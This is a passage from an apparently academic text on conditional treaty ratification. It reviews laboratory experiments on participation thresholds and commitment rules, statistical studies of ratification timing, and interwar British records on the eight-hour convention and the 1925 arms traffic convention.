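This result requires repeated decisions, which annual climate pledges could provide. Ratification involves much less repetition, because a parliament that has approved a conditional instrument will not normally revise it every year in response to its neighbours. The single-round result therefore fits most treaties better, and it allows for either widespread ratification or widespread waiting.

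## Laboratory experiments on conditional commitments and participation thresholds

Theory allows for both widespread ratification and widespread waiting, so economists have run experiments to see which one people reach. Volunteers play a game like the fishing example for real money, under rules that the experimenters vary. In the games described here, players decide whether or how much to contribute to a public good, and without a special rule they face a prisoner's dilemma.

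### Voting on a threshold

McEvoy and colleagues tested their model of voting on a threshold with 72 subjects, in twelve groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. Players began each round with 10 points. Each member of a successful coalition contributed all 10, and each contribution normally gave every player in the group 4.5 points. All six contributions counted in half of the groups, but only the first three did in the other half, so three members were enough to produce the full benefit there. In some groups, certain players benefited more than others, but this made no clear difference, and the figures below combine these groups with the rest.

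The players had a minute to vote for a participation threshold from one to six, and could see each other's votes as they changed them. The most popular number became the threshold. They then had another minute to join the coalition or refuse. Each decision was final and the others saw it at once, so players knew when the coalition could not form without them.

| Result | All six needed | Three enough |
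|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group adopted the efficient threshold (six or three) | 71.7% | 49.2% |
| Share of those rounds in which the coalition then formed | 95.4% | 47.5% |
| Rounds in which a coalition formed under any threshold | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The last row understates the contrast because a group in which nobody contributed still earned 54 per cent of the maximum when three contributors were enough, but only 37 per cent when all six were needed. The groups therefore obtained about 32 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation when three were enough and about 80 per cent when all six were needed.

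The payoffs may explain this. When all six players were needed and the threshold was six, each typically earned 27 points if everyone joined and 10 if anyone refused. When three were enough and the threshold was three, each member earned 13.5 points and each outsider 23.5. Members still earned more than the 10 points everyone got without a coalition, but 10 fewer than the outsiders. Many players would not accept this, and the coalition failed in 31 of the 59 rounds in which groups adopted a threshold of three. In 18 of those failures, the player who blocked the coalition had voted for that threshold. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to the dislike of inequality in their model, in which such a player hopes that three others will form the coalition but would rather it failed than be one of the three.

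The same dislike can explain why 27 per cent of the votes in these groups went to a threshold of six. A member earned 13.5 points under either threshold, but a threshold of six left no outsiders earning 23.5. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that some environmental treaties may require full or nearly full participation for this reason, even where fewer members would be more efficient.

The inequality explanation is plausible but not the only one. Because the groups stayed together, a player could also block a coalition in one round to push the others into carrying the burden in the next. Each version of the game had only three groups, so a few stubborn people could have greatly affected the percentages. McEvoy and colleagues also did not run a version without a threshold. They compare their 87.5 per cent with 22 to 60.5 per cent in three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no threshold,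 which is a looser comparison than one within a single experiment.

Encouragingly for treaties, hardly any players used the veto that a threshold of six gave each of them. However, everyone in those groups stood to gain from full participation. The experiment therefore supports Kohnz's case for requiring everyone when all can gain, but it does not test what happens when one state would lose. The less favourable version, in which not everyone was needed, may also be more common, since McEvoy points out in *Not It* that most coalitions formed to increase contributions to a public good do not require every user to take part.

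### One common commitment or separate ones

A threshold determines how many states must join, but the states also have to agree on what each will do. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three ways of negotiating this at a laboratory in Munich with 500 subjects, most of them in their twenties. The subjects played five rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round, and earned about €20 on average for 90 minutes.

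In the main version, the four players started with different amounts, from 80 to 200 units, and each unit that anyone invested paid a player between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on that player's role. The group did best when it invested 300 of a possible 360 units. Players first chose whether to take part in negotiations, then exchanged proposals for three minutes, and then decided whether to commit. After that, everyone chose how much to invest.

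The negotiations took one of three forms:

- With individual commitments, each participant decided only on its own contribution, as states did under the Paris Agreement on climate change.
- With a complex common commitment, the participants had to agree unanimously on a list giving a separate amount for each of them, as states attempted in the Kyoto negotiations.
- With a uniform common commitment, each participant proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all of them.

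The uniform rule is a simple kind of conditional commitment. A player who proposes 60 units is offering to invest 60 if all the other participants must invest at least that much, and cannot be committed to more than the others. The player with the lowest proposal has a reason to raise it, because doing so raises everyone's contribution.

The table shows average investment as a percentage of the best level for the group. Enforcement means the rules of the game made players invest at least what they had committed.

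| Form of commitment | Unequal players, enforced | Unequal players, not enforced | Equal players, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 45 | 34 | 41 |
| Complex common | 48 | 34 | 58 |
| Uniform common | 83 | 52 | 57 |

With unequal players and enforcement, between 82 and 88 per cent of players took part under each form, so participation does not explain the difference. The complex negotiations did badly because only 43 per cent ended in an agreement. Those that succeeded produced commitments averaging 87 per cent of the best level. Players had many possible ways to divide the burden and no obvious one to settle on. Few said afterwards that they had needed more time, so lack of time was apparently not the main obstacle.

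Schmidt and Ockenfels tested this explanation by making the players identical, which made equal shares the obvious choice. The uniform rule lost its advantage, and they conclude that the advantage had come mainly from the lack of an obvious division. The figures only partly support this, because most of the gap closed through worse results under the uniform rule. Investment fell by 26 points under that rule and rose by 10 under the complex one. Participation was somewhat lower with identical players, which may explain some of the fall.

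Players without enforcement were closer to the position of a state that has signed but not ratified. Their promises had some effect even though breaking them carried no penalty, whereas purely selfish players would have invested nothing. Under the uniform rule, players promised 78 per cent of the best level and invested 52 per cent, while with individual commitments they promised 65 per cent and invested 34 per cent. Enforcement added 31 points under the uniform rule but only 11 with individual commitments, where the commitments to be enforced were smaller.

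Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that changing the form of negotiation would not automatically produce more cooperation in the real world, and that the number of parties might matter. They also see a serious problem with applying their rule to 192 countries, because the least willing country would set the level for all. They therefore favour starting with a few main emitters and bringing in others later through trade measures and financial support.

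### Making an offer depend on other offers

Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, tested something closer to conditional ratification. Their subjects were 96 undergraduates in Istanbul, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 points per round, and every point contributed gave each of the four group members 0.4 points. Players decided at the same time whether to consent to an agreement and how much to contribute if it failed. The agreement took effect only if all four consented.

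In half of the groups, the agreement committed everyone to contribute all 20 points, which gave each player 32. In the other half, it committed them to contribute 10, which gave each player 26. If nobody contributed, each player kept 20.

The two treatments had the same results in the first round. Although 83 per cent of players consented, only 5 of the 12 groups in each treatment reached an agreement, because one refusal was enough to prevent it. By the third round, 10 of the 12 groups in the full-agreement treatment had reached one, and over the whole experiment these groups agreed in 93 of 120 rounds. Groups in the half-agreement treatment continued to reach agreement only about half of the time.

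A less demanding agreement thus attracted less support. Some of the players who refused it offered to contribute more than the 10 points it required, and Gürdal and colleagues think they were probably signalling that the group could do better. Other players did not follow, and these offers had faded by the last three rounds. Few players did this, but their behaviour suggests that weakening a treaty to make it easier to accept can lose the support of those who want most from it.

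The safest choice for a player was to consent and contribute nothing if the agreement failed. Offering a generous contribution even without an agreement gave the others a reason to refuse, although refusing the full agreement left a player better off only if the other three would contribute more than 30 points in total anyway. At most about a fifth of players made the safe choice at the start, but more than half did by the tenth round, so players evidently had to learn the logic of conditional offers.

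Gürdal and colleagues conclude that conditional commitments can increase contributions. Their experiment shows that a full conditional agreement works better than a half one, but it doesn't measure how much players gain from having a conditional option at all, because they ran no treatment without the agreement.

Heidelberg researchers have compared conditional commitments with ordinary voluntary contributions, first in Reischmann's *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015). In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) let each player choose a number *k* and promise to contribute if at least *k* players, including themselves, contributed. According to Gürdal and colleagues, players contributed more than under the voluntary system, and the results mostly matched the prediction that repeated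 play would settle on efficient outcomes. In some treatments, players did not know how much the others stood to gain, which makes the game slightly more like diplomacy.

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extended the idea from yes-or-no decisions to amounts. Each player makes two conditional offers, as in Oechssler's later version. Oechssler lists the 2022 version among those tested in experiments, and reports that Casari and colleagues (2025) found the mechanism worked in groups of up to 15.

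Group size matters most when everyone must consent. If each of 15 players independently accepted an agreement at the 93 per cent rate seen in the Istanbul groups with the full agreement, all 15 would accept in only about 36 per cent of rounds. A condition that requires only a minimum number of players or a minimum total amount can still be met if a few players refuse.

Oechssler's 2026 paper mentions a small trial outside the laboratory, though it contains no new experiment. He and the economist Georg Weizsäcker organised a fund-raiser for Ukraine in which people promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised the same amount or more. A promise of €50, for example, depended on 50 people promising €50 or more. The appeal raised over €60,000. Members of the public can evidently understand such a condition and will commit their own money under it. However, Oechssler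 does not report what an ordinary appeal would have raised, and the donors shared a cause, whereas states negotiating a treaty are often competitors.

### How far the results apply to states

Experiments can separate the effect of a rule from the reasons for choosing it. States may write a high threshold into a treaty because they already expect everyone to join, in which case the treaty's success would not show that the threshold helped. Schmidt and Ockenfels assigned the form of negotiation themselves, so they could attribute the difference in investment to it. Some laboratory procedures also resemble ratification, as in the threshold experiment, where players joined one after another in full view.

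Even the failures in these experiments are only suggestive of what states would do. Governments have experienced negotiators, can offer each other concessions on other subjects, and can spend years looking for a compromise, so they may succeed where students with three minutes fail. One could still argue that failures carry over to states more reliably than successes, because forty governments seem unlikely to agree on a list of separate contributions if four people who can see what every proposal would pay each of them cannot.

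Most of these experiments also guarantee compliance, because the computer carries out whatever the players have agreed. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* partly defends this assumption on the grounds that treaties in force are legally binding and states are more likely to keep commitments they have made binding. It accepts that commitments are cheap talk in its model if countries can freely go back on them. Treaty obligations probably lie between the enforced and unenforced versions of the Munich experiment, which would still leave the uniform rule ahead.

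The omission of legislatures is more serious. In all of these games, the person who negotiates or votes on the rule also decides whether to join, usually within minutes, and doesn't need approval from a parliament that may reject the agreement. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the stage between signature and ratification, when a government may want the treaty but be unable to get it ratified.

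Governments also know less about the consequences than the players did. Reischmann and Oechssler hid players' gains from each other, but a government may not know even its own. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that in experiments on climate cooperation, groups can coordinate to avoid a disaster when they know exactly how much they must contribute, but coordination collapses when that amount is uncertain. A conditional offer does not remove this difficulty, because a state that does not know what the treaty is worth cannot easily decide what to ask for in return.

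The games also left out rivalry. They paid nobody for making another player worse off, while a state may value a treaty partly because it makes a competitor worse off. The blocked coalitions suggest how such motives might work. A player who refused to be the third member gave up 3.5 points and denied each outsider 13.5. If strangers will do this over small sums, governments with a long history of conflict may do it more readily. But officials may care less than students about unequal payoffs. Surveys of climate delegates can help check this.

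Players had a minute or a few minutes to decide, and in the threshold experiment a player who let the time run out counted as refusing, whereas a government can wait for decades and still join. Laboratory groups that failed could also try again almost at once, but a treaty may get only one attempt. The Istanbul groups with the full agreement went from 5 successes in 12 to 10 in 12 within two rounds, so their first-round result is the better guide for such a treaty. Among the Munich players, participation did not change over the five rounds, and investment fell slightly and at a similar rate under all three forms, so the uniform rule's advantage did not come from learning. This makes a simple common obligation a safer choice for a treaty that states will negotiate once than a conditional procedure that participants have to learn by trial and error.

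## Statistical and survey studies of when states ratify

Depositaries record when each state signs and ratifies a treaty, and researchers use these dates to study what makes states ratify sooner or later. The records reflect things that the laboratory games left out, such as parliaments, rivalries and delays lasting years, but the dates do not show why a government acted.

Event history analysis, a common method, estimates how likely a state that has not yet ratified is to do so in a given year, and how that likelihood varies with features of the state or the treaty. If 4 of the 40 states ratify the tuna convention in its first year and 9 of the remaining 36 in its second, the yearly rate has risen from 10 to 25 per cent, and a researcher would look for what changed. States that have not ratified by the end of the study stay in the calculation because their years of inaction lower the estimated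 rate.

### Whether thresholds speed up ratification

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, addresses this question most directly. Its abstract presents participation thresholds as a common response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. According to its full title, these thresholds "facilitate" ratification. Drafters would also need to know the size of the effect to weigh it against the risk of a veto.

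If thresholds influence governments as the theory suggests, ratifications of the tuna convention should speed up as the count approaches twenty, because each new deposit is then more likely to be the one that brings the treaty into force. They might slow down afterwards, as Kohnz's model implies. However, the same pattern could appear even if no government cared about the threshold. If most parliaments need about three years to approve a fishing treaty, many deposits will come in the third and fourth years, and the count may well pass twenty midway through that period. A better test would compare similar treaties with different thresholds. If the threshold matters, ratifications should speed up just before the fifteenth deposit for a treaty that needs fifteen, and just before the thirtieth for one that needs thirty.

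Similar treaties with different thresholds are hard to find, because negotiators choose the threshold to suit the subject. Diallo (2015), in a research project at Temple University, argues that thresholds are highest where collective action is hardest, because states want protection against free riders. If so, treaties with high thresholds would attract ratifications slowly even if the thresholds helped, and a simple comparison would understate their benefit. It would overstate the benefit if negotiators set high thresholds mainly when they already expect everyone to join.

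### Which thresholds delegates prefer

Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, used a worldwide survey of delegates to climate negotiations to find out which thresholds they would want in a future climate treaty. Their answers differed by type of country:

- Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour a large minimum number of members.
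- Industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters.
- Delegates from countries in transition wanted to keep the required share of emissions fairly low, so that the treaty could enter into force without their signature.

The last answer is surprising because bargaining theory predicts that a pivotal state can demand concessions, yet these delegates apparently preferred not to be pivotal. One possible reason is that a state whose absence blocks a treaty comes under heavy pressure to join, while a state that isn't needed can stay out quietly and still benefit from the others' emission cuts.

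The climate delegates surveyed disagreed about the threshold, whereas countries in some models readily agree on one. McEvoy and colleagues assumed that no state knows in advance whether it will be a member, but climate delegates know their country's emissions and bargaining power.

It is less clear whether officials share the students' dislike of unequal payoffs. Small countries may want a large membership because they resent free riders, or because they would suffer most if the treaty achieved little. National interest is enough to explain all three answers, so the laboratory results on fairness may apply only partly to officials. These are also the preferences of treaty negotiators, and parliaments may have different ones.

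### Why signature and ratification can diverge

Some evidence suggests that taking part in a treaty's negotiations has little influence on ratification. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz compared signatures and ratifications of 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. The treaties were open to every state and dealt with global concerns, including human rights, crime, trade and the environment. The data covered 193 states up to 2008.

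Elsig and Milewicz argue that diplomats who help write a treaty become attached to the text and feel bound by the compromises they made with other negotiators, so they urge their governments to sign. Elsig and Milewicz could not observe this attachment directly, so they measured participation instead, using the size of each state's mission to the United Nations in New York for all 52 treaties. For 13 prominent treaties, they also had the size of each state's delegation to the talks.

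Each additional diplomat at its New York mission made a state 0.8 to 1.9 per cent more likely to sign, depending on which other factors the model included. A state with 19 diplomats there was 1.14 to 1.37 times as likely to sign as a state with two. Each additional member of its delegation to the talks made a state 1.5 to 5.3 per cent more likely to sign. The size of the mission had no statistically significant effect on ratification, and the size of the delegation had a significant effect in only one of three models.

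Almost all of the ten most frequent signatories were established western democracies, while new democracies in eastern Europe led in ratification. Security treaties were more than twice as likely to be signed as environmental ones, but only 43 to 45 per cent more likely to be ratified.

A large delegation may reflect a state's interest in a treaty as much as increase it. A government that cares about tuna, for example, will probably send more people to a tuna conference and be readier to sign. Elsig and Milewicz allowed for a state's wealth and tested its material power, but neither measures how much the state wanted a particular treaty. They attribute the different result for ratification to domestic politics, which diplomats do not control. This explanation is plausible, but their index of domestic political constraints had no significant effect on either signature or ratification.

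None of the study's variables records what other states had already done, which is its main limitation for the question of waiting. A signatory that held back because its rivals had not ratified would look the same in the data as one whose parliament was hostile. The study does show that a large number of signatures does not reliably predict how many ratifications will follow.

### Whether demanding treaties put states off

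States might also stay out of a treaty because its obligations are too demanding. Some scholars believe states face a choice between a strict treaty with few members and a weak one with many. Their standard example is a plan to protect the Mediterranean, on which governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping.

In *Is There a ‘Depth versus Participation’ Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested how treaty design affects ratification, using more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950. They expected fewer states to ratify treaties with specific obligations, monitoring or enforcement, because these make joining more burdensome and changing course later harder. They expected more states to ratify treaties that offered financial or technical assistance.

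Specific obligations had a small negative effect that was not statistically significant, and monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Assistance clearly increased the number of ratifications, and so did weak forms of dispute settlement. Bernauer and colleagues call this good news for international cooperation, because countries do not appear to avoid treaties that require more of them.

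The result suggests that negotiators could add some monitoring to environmental treaties without driving many states away. That is encouraging for treaties that need inspection to work, though states may well object more to inspectors at a weapons laboratory than to reports on air pollution.

Counting ratifications can also hide reluctance among the states that a treaty affects most. The Kyoto Protocol set precise emission targets for only some countries. The others could ratify it without accepting a target, so their ratifications are weak evidence of whether states will accept demanding obligations. The United States would have had a target, and it did not ratify. If the tuna convention capped only the five largest fleets, thirty-five states might ratify it promptly without making the stock any better protected.

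### Whether one ratification leads to another

Economists call participation a strategic complement if one state's membership makes joining more attractive to others, and a strategic substitute if it makes joining less attractive. In the assurance game version of the fishing example, Norland's ratification is a complement to Valmark's. It would be a substitute if Norland's cap alone were enough to restore the stock.

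In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) developed a way to estimate the direction and strength of this effect from ratification dates. In his model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time, so each government would eventually join even if it ignored the others. Ratifications come faster if memberships are complements and more slowly if they are substitutes. Wagner applied the method to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, preferential trade agreements in Europe and Germany's bilateral investment treaties. He also used the estimated model to examine how these treaties would have developed under different conditions, to explore why the governments' decisions depended on each other.

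Such a model can reveal more from ratification dates than a simple count can, but its results depend on assumptions about how the benefit grows. If the benefit of protecting the ozone layer rose suddenly for every state, for example because substitutes for the harmful chemicals became cheaper, researchers using a model that assumed steady growth could mistake the resulting rush to ratify for influence among states.

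A broader study by the political scientist Skyler Cranmer and four colleagues covered 198 environmental agreements between 1972 and 2000. *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019), from Cranmer's research centre, the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, reports that one country's ratification usually made others more likely to ratify, but sometimes made them less likely. Countries were also less likely to ratify an agreement when others on their own continent had done so, perhaps because they could enjoy a cleaner environment through their neighbours' efforts.

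The researchers' main example is the United Nations climate convention of 1992. In their model, Russia would have had only a 40 per cent chance of signing it if the United States had not acted. American support also made Nigeria, Thailand and Uruguay more likely to join, although none of them had close direct ties to the United States. Because these estimates concern events that did not happen, their accuracy depends on the model.

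If the general finding is right, complements were more common than substitutes among these agreements, which is encouraging for a state considering ratifying first. But the later states were not necessarily waiting for others to ratify. They may have learned from the earlier ratifications that the treaty was workable, or an early member may have pressed them to join.

Schneider and Urpelainen (2013), in *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification*, studied this kind of pressure in a dispute over trade in genetically modified organisms. The European Union promoted a treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, that allowed governments to restrict such trade as a precaution. The United States defended a stricter requirement for scientific evidence. Schneider and Urpelainen expected the European Union to entice other states to ratify and the United States to discourage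 them. They found that those states' decisions reflected their relations with, and dependence on, the two powers.

A powerful state that opposes a treaty can thus weaken it by deterring other states from joining, as well as by staying out itself. If Valmark buys most of Ostland's exports, Ostland may stay out of the tuna convention to avoid offending Valmark, even though it would not mind being the only state to cap its catch. A written condition in Ostland's ratification would not help, because Ostland is not afraid of going first.

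### Why clusters do not prove waiting

When states ratify in quick succession, they may have been waiting a long time for each other, or they may be responding to an outside event. Elsig and Milewicz report that signatures of the United Nations convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131 within three months of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The attacks gave every government a reason to sign at the same time, which is a much simpler explanation for the 89 later signatures than influence between states. A researcher who had only the dates might instead conclude that the first 42 signatures had reassured the other 89 states, or that each new signature encouraged the next. Data by calendar year would make these explanations even harder to tell apart, because all 89 signatures would fall in 2001 and their order would be lost. Many of the same states took much longer to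 ratify, but clustered ratifications raise the same problem.

Deadlines can have this effect too. If the tuna convention's first meeting will divide the quotas among its members, ten states may deposit their ratifications the month before so they can vote. Regional organisations also coordinate ratification. A briefing note by the advocacy group KEI (2024) cites the Council of the European Union's February 2018 decision to conclude the Marrakesh Treaty, on access to books for blind people, on behalf of the Union. If a dataset listed the member states separately, one joint decision would look like more than two dozen governments following each other.

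Researchers can control for regional differences and for shocks that affect all states in a given year. A more convincing test would find a delay in one state's ratification whose causes were unrelated to the treaty, and check whether other states also held back. The United States Senate may be a source of such delays. Kelley and Pevehouse (2015) argue in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* that the Senate has limited time, so even a treaty with enough support can stall while senators are busy with other business. Their statistical analysis supports this. If other states' ratifications also slowed whenever the Senate's calendar was full, that would be fairly good evidence that they were waiting for the United States, provided the same events were not keeping their own parliaments busy.

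A state may also begin to cooperate before it ratifies. *Before Ratification*, an article on when treaties change domestic policy, argues that a state that expects to benefit from a treaty may adopt the required policies early to make other states more likely to ratify. In a dataset of ratification dates, that state would appear to be waiting even though it had already adopted the policies.

### Treaties missing from the data

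Researchers can easily miss treaties that never enter into force if they start from a list of treaties in force or choose well-known ones. This omission can make thresholds look better than they are.

Suppose states conclude 20 treaties with low thresholds and 20 with high ones. All 20 treaties with low thresholds enter into force, after five years on average. Only 10 of those with high thresholds do so, but they take three years, because states hurry to ratify once success seems likely. A researcher who studied only the 30 treaties in force would find that high thresholds bring treaties into force two years sooner, but would miss that half of the treaties with high thresholds never entered into force.

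Event history analysis can handle treaties that have not yet entered into force, as long as the researcher includes them. Elsig and Milewicz chose their 52 treaties by when states concluded them, so a treaty did not have to be in force to qualify. For a smaller group of prominent treaties, they required at least 200,000 Google results for the full title, and then found figures on delegations for 13 of the 19 that passed. A treaty that never entered into force may attract less attention than one that did, although a famous failure can attract more.

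Datasets of ratifications cannot include treaties that negotiators abandoned because they expected too few states to ratify them. This may partly explain why Bernauer and colleagues found that demanding obligations had so little effect on ratification. If negotiators dropped the drafts that would have deterred states, the remaining treaties were those whose demands states were willing to accept.

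Even a complete list of treaties would give an incomplete picture if it counted every state equally. When 39 of the 40 states have ratified the tuna convention and only Valmark has not, the ratification rate is 97.5 per cent, but the convention is not in force for any state if its terms require Valmark's ratification first.

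## Written conditions between the wars: the eight-hour day and the arms trade

Ratification dates seldom show which state a government was waiting for. Between the wars, however, several governments named other states in their ratifications of two conventions, one on working hours and one on the arms trade. British members of Parliament asked about both so often that the ministers' answers form a fairly continuous record, which makes it possible to check whether written conditions worked as theory suggests.

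### Working hours and foreign competition

The *International Labor Convention (No. 1) Limiting the Hours of Work* (1919) set a limit of eight hours a day and forty-eight a week for work in industry. The International Labour Organisation (ILO), which the Treaty of Versailles had created earlier that year, adopted it at its first conference, in Washington. The treaty's labour chapter, reproduced in the League of Nations Union's *Provisions relating to Labour contained in the Treaty of Peace*, lists a maximum working day among the improvements urgently required. The chapter also gives a reason for acting together: a nation that keeps inhumane conditions is an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs.

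The obstacle was foreign competition. Suppose a cotton mill cuts its week from 54 hours to 48, and its workers keep their weekly wage but produce no more per hour. The labour cost of each yard of cloth rises by 12.5 per cent, and a foreign mill still working 54 hours can undersell it. A government may therefore want the shorter week only if its competitors adopt it too, which is the assurance game again.

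Many governments had nevertheless shortened working hours on their own. In March 1924, according to Hansard (1924), the Minister of Labour told Parliament that Belgium, France, Italy, Japan and Poland had not ratified the convention but already limited hours by law or decree. Germany, Switzerland and others had passed eight-hour laws since the armistice. By June, more than twenty states had such laws, "of varying scope", but the minister could name only five that had ratified: Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece, India and Romania. India had accepted less than the others because, according to Hansard, the convention allowed it a 60-hour week.

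Competition had therefore not stopped these governments from limiting hours at home. Ratification would have committed them to keeping the limit. A parliament can relax its own law when foreign competition begins to hurt, but a state that has ratified a convention gives up that freedom, which is risky if its competitors have kept theirs. Some of the national laws probably also fell short of the convention, so ratifying would have meant tightening them.

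The eight-hour convention had entered into force on 13 June 1921 with only a handful of ratifications, so no state could stop it from taking effect. The problem was that it did not bind the countries whose competition the others feared.

### Who was waiting for whom

According to the minister's list in Hansard (1938), eighteen countries, including Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia and India, had ratified outright by March 1938, and four had ratified conditionally. Britain, Germany, Japan and Switzerland had done neither. The table shows what would have happened to the four conditional ratifications if Britain and Germany had ratified without conditions.

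| State | Whose ratification it was waiting for | If Britain and Germany had ratified | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Germany and Britain | Takes effect | None |
| Latvia | Three states "of chief industrial importance" | Takes effect | None |
| Italy | Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland | Remains suspended | Switzerland |
| Austria | Europe's main industrial states that belonged to the ILO, and the neighbours with which Austria had economic relations | Remains suspended | Switzerland, Italy, Hungary and Yugoslavia |

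Italy's ratification depended on ratification by five other states. Belgium had already ratified. Ratification by Britain and Germany would also have brought France's into effect, leaving only Switzerland. If Switzerland had ratified as well, Italy would have been bound, and Austria would have been waiting only for Hungary and Yugoslavia, though a strict reading of its condition might also have included Liechtenstein. Ratification by Britain, Germany and Switzerland would thus have bound those three states and three others, including France and Italy.

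No two states in this chain were waiting for each other, so the circular deadlock that worried Fitzmaurice could not arise. But the chain was hard to start. If Britain alone had ratified, France's ratification would have remained suspended because Germany had not ratified, and Italy's and Austria's would have remained suspended too. Britain would have been bound while its main competitors on the continent were not. Germany would have been in the same position if it alone had ratified. France's condition protected France from being bound first, but it offered Britain nothing unless Germany also ratified.

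It was unclear which countries counted as states of chief industrial importance, and therefore whether Latvia's condition had been met. Belgium, Canada and India had all ratified by 1938. If those three counted, Latvia's ratification should have taken effect, yet the minister still listed it as conditional. In 1927 a minister had told Parliament that Britain was one of the states Latvia was waiting for (Hansard 1927), although under the 1938 wording any three states of chief industrial importance would do.

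None of the four conditions named the United States, although its government had convened the Washington conference. The country did not belong to the ILO in 1924, and Austria's condition expressly counted only main industrial states that were members. France and Italy had also chosen states that could realistically have joined when they wrote their conditions. By 1938 this was no longer true of Germany, which had left the League of Nations in 1933, as the history *U.S. Ratification Failure* notes. That year a member of Parliament asked the minister to find out on what conditions Germany would ratify, but the official record shows no reply.

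### Britain and simultaneous ratification

The large states could have overcome the difficulty of starting the chain by ratifying together. On 8 and 9 September 1924, the labour ministers of Britain, Belgium, France and Germany met in Berne to discuss the obstacles to ratification. After the British government changed that autumn, a member of Parliament asked the new Minister of Labour, Sir Arthur Steel-Maitland, whether he would approach France and Germany about ratifying simultaneously. According to Hansard, he answered that there had been no further negotiations and that he did not think the moment "opportune".

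He gave no fuller reason in that exchange. His caution had some basis, because simultaneous ratification depends on other countries being willing to ratify, and he had last heard that the matter "had not advanced much in Germany". His predecessor, Thomas Shaw, suggested that the German labour minister had since recommended ratification, but the minister would still have needed the support of the rest of the German government.

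Ratification may also have required more of Britain than of its neighbours. In Hansard's *International Labour Conventions*, a minister's list of places that had passed eight-hour laws since the armistice includes Luxembourg and the Canadian province of British Columbia, but not Britain. France and Germany would have been committing themselves to keep something they already had in some form, whereas Britain would probably have needed a new law and a debate over it among employers, unions and parties.

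Other British decisions suggest that the fear of going first was not the main obstacle. In 1926, the same government proposed to eleven other states that they all ratify the arms convention simultaneously, and in 1930 its successor ratified that convention on a written condition. British ministers thus used both ways of avoiding the risk when they wanted a treaty. Yet Britain appears in none of the lists of conditional ratifiers of the hours convention. If it had feared only being undercut by France and Germany, it could have made its ratification conditional on theirs, as France had done with Britain and Germany.

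A government may also pay little attention to ratifications that are conditional on its own, and they can influence it only if it knows about them. In the same exchange, another member asked how many countries had ratified subject to British ratification. Steel-Maitland, the responsible minister, warned that he was speaking from memory and could think only of Italy. He did not recall Austria, which had made one of the first conditional ratifications in June 1924 and was waiting for Britain among other states.

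Belgium attended the Berne meeting and competed with all three of the other countries there, yet by February 1927 it had ratified unconditionally. Czechoslovakia, which bordered both Germany and Austria, had done so by 1924. An exposed industrial economy could evidently ratify despite fear of foreign competition, so it is harder to accept competition as a complete explanation for why other governments held back.

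### Spain drops its condition

In November 1930, according to Hansard, Spain was still one of five conditional ratifiers. By 1938 it was one of eighteen states that had ratified outright. Neither Britain nor Germany had ratified in the meantime. The other new outright ratifiers were Argentina, Canada, Colombia, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Lithuania, Nicaragua and Uruguay. The minister in 1930 did not say which states Spain was waiting for, but it is unlikely to have been any of these, so Spain probably gave up its condition without its being met.

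The most likely reason is the change of government in 1931, when Spain became a republic. The new government may have wanted the convention more than the monarchy had. Whatever the reason, Spain's decision fits the view that a state can drop such a condition on its own. It also suggests that by the late 1930s France, Italy, Austria and Latvia were choosing to remain unbound, however sincere their conditions had been at first, because each could have done what Spain did.

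Conditional ratification extended beyond working hours. In January 1928, Hungary ratified an ILO convention on white lead, a poisonous paint pigment. The League of Nations' *Present Situation as Regards International Engagements Registered with the Secretariat* (1928) lists this among the ratifications, with a note that the convention would not come into force for Hungary until France, Britain and Germany had ratified. The League was thus willing to record a conditional ratification together with its condition.

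### The arms convention and Britain's list

In September 1919, at Saint-Germain-en-Laye near Paris, 28 states signed a convention to regulate the arms trade. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) attributes the convention's failure to the United States, which took part in the negotiations and then ignored the result. The League decided that an arms treaty had to include the Americans and called a new conference, held in Geneva from 4 May to 17 June 1925.

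On the last day of the conference, delegates signed a convention under which governments would license arms exports and publish figures on them. The text in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 1355/1917 Pt 6 'Arms Traffic Convention'* makes France the depositary and requires fourteen ratifications before France draws up the first formal record of their deposit. The convention was to enter into force four months after that record.

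Any fourteen ratifications would meet the threshold, so an arms-exporting state had no assurance that its rivals would be among them. A British manufacturer that had to obtain a licence could lose an order to a Belgian or Czech firm that did not, and the customer would get the weapons anyway. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, therefore proposed that the arms-producing states ratify simultaneously, and approached Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United States, as Hansard's *Arms Traffic Convention* records.

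By November 1926, the replies indicated "no immediate prospect" of ratification by all eleven (Hansard, 1926). Britain continued to wait, and Chamberlain said in April 1928 that the government would be glad to ratify when others did so at the same time (Hansard, 1928). Simultaneous ratification was easy for Britain to propose, but because it required all eleven states to take part, one reluctant government could prevent it. By December 1929, France and the Netherlands had ratified without waiting for the others to do so on the same day (Hansard, 1929).

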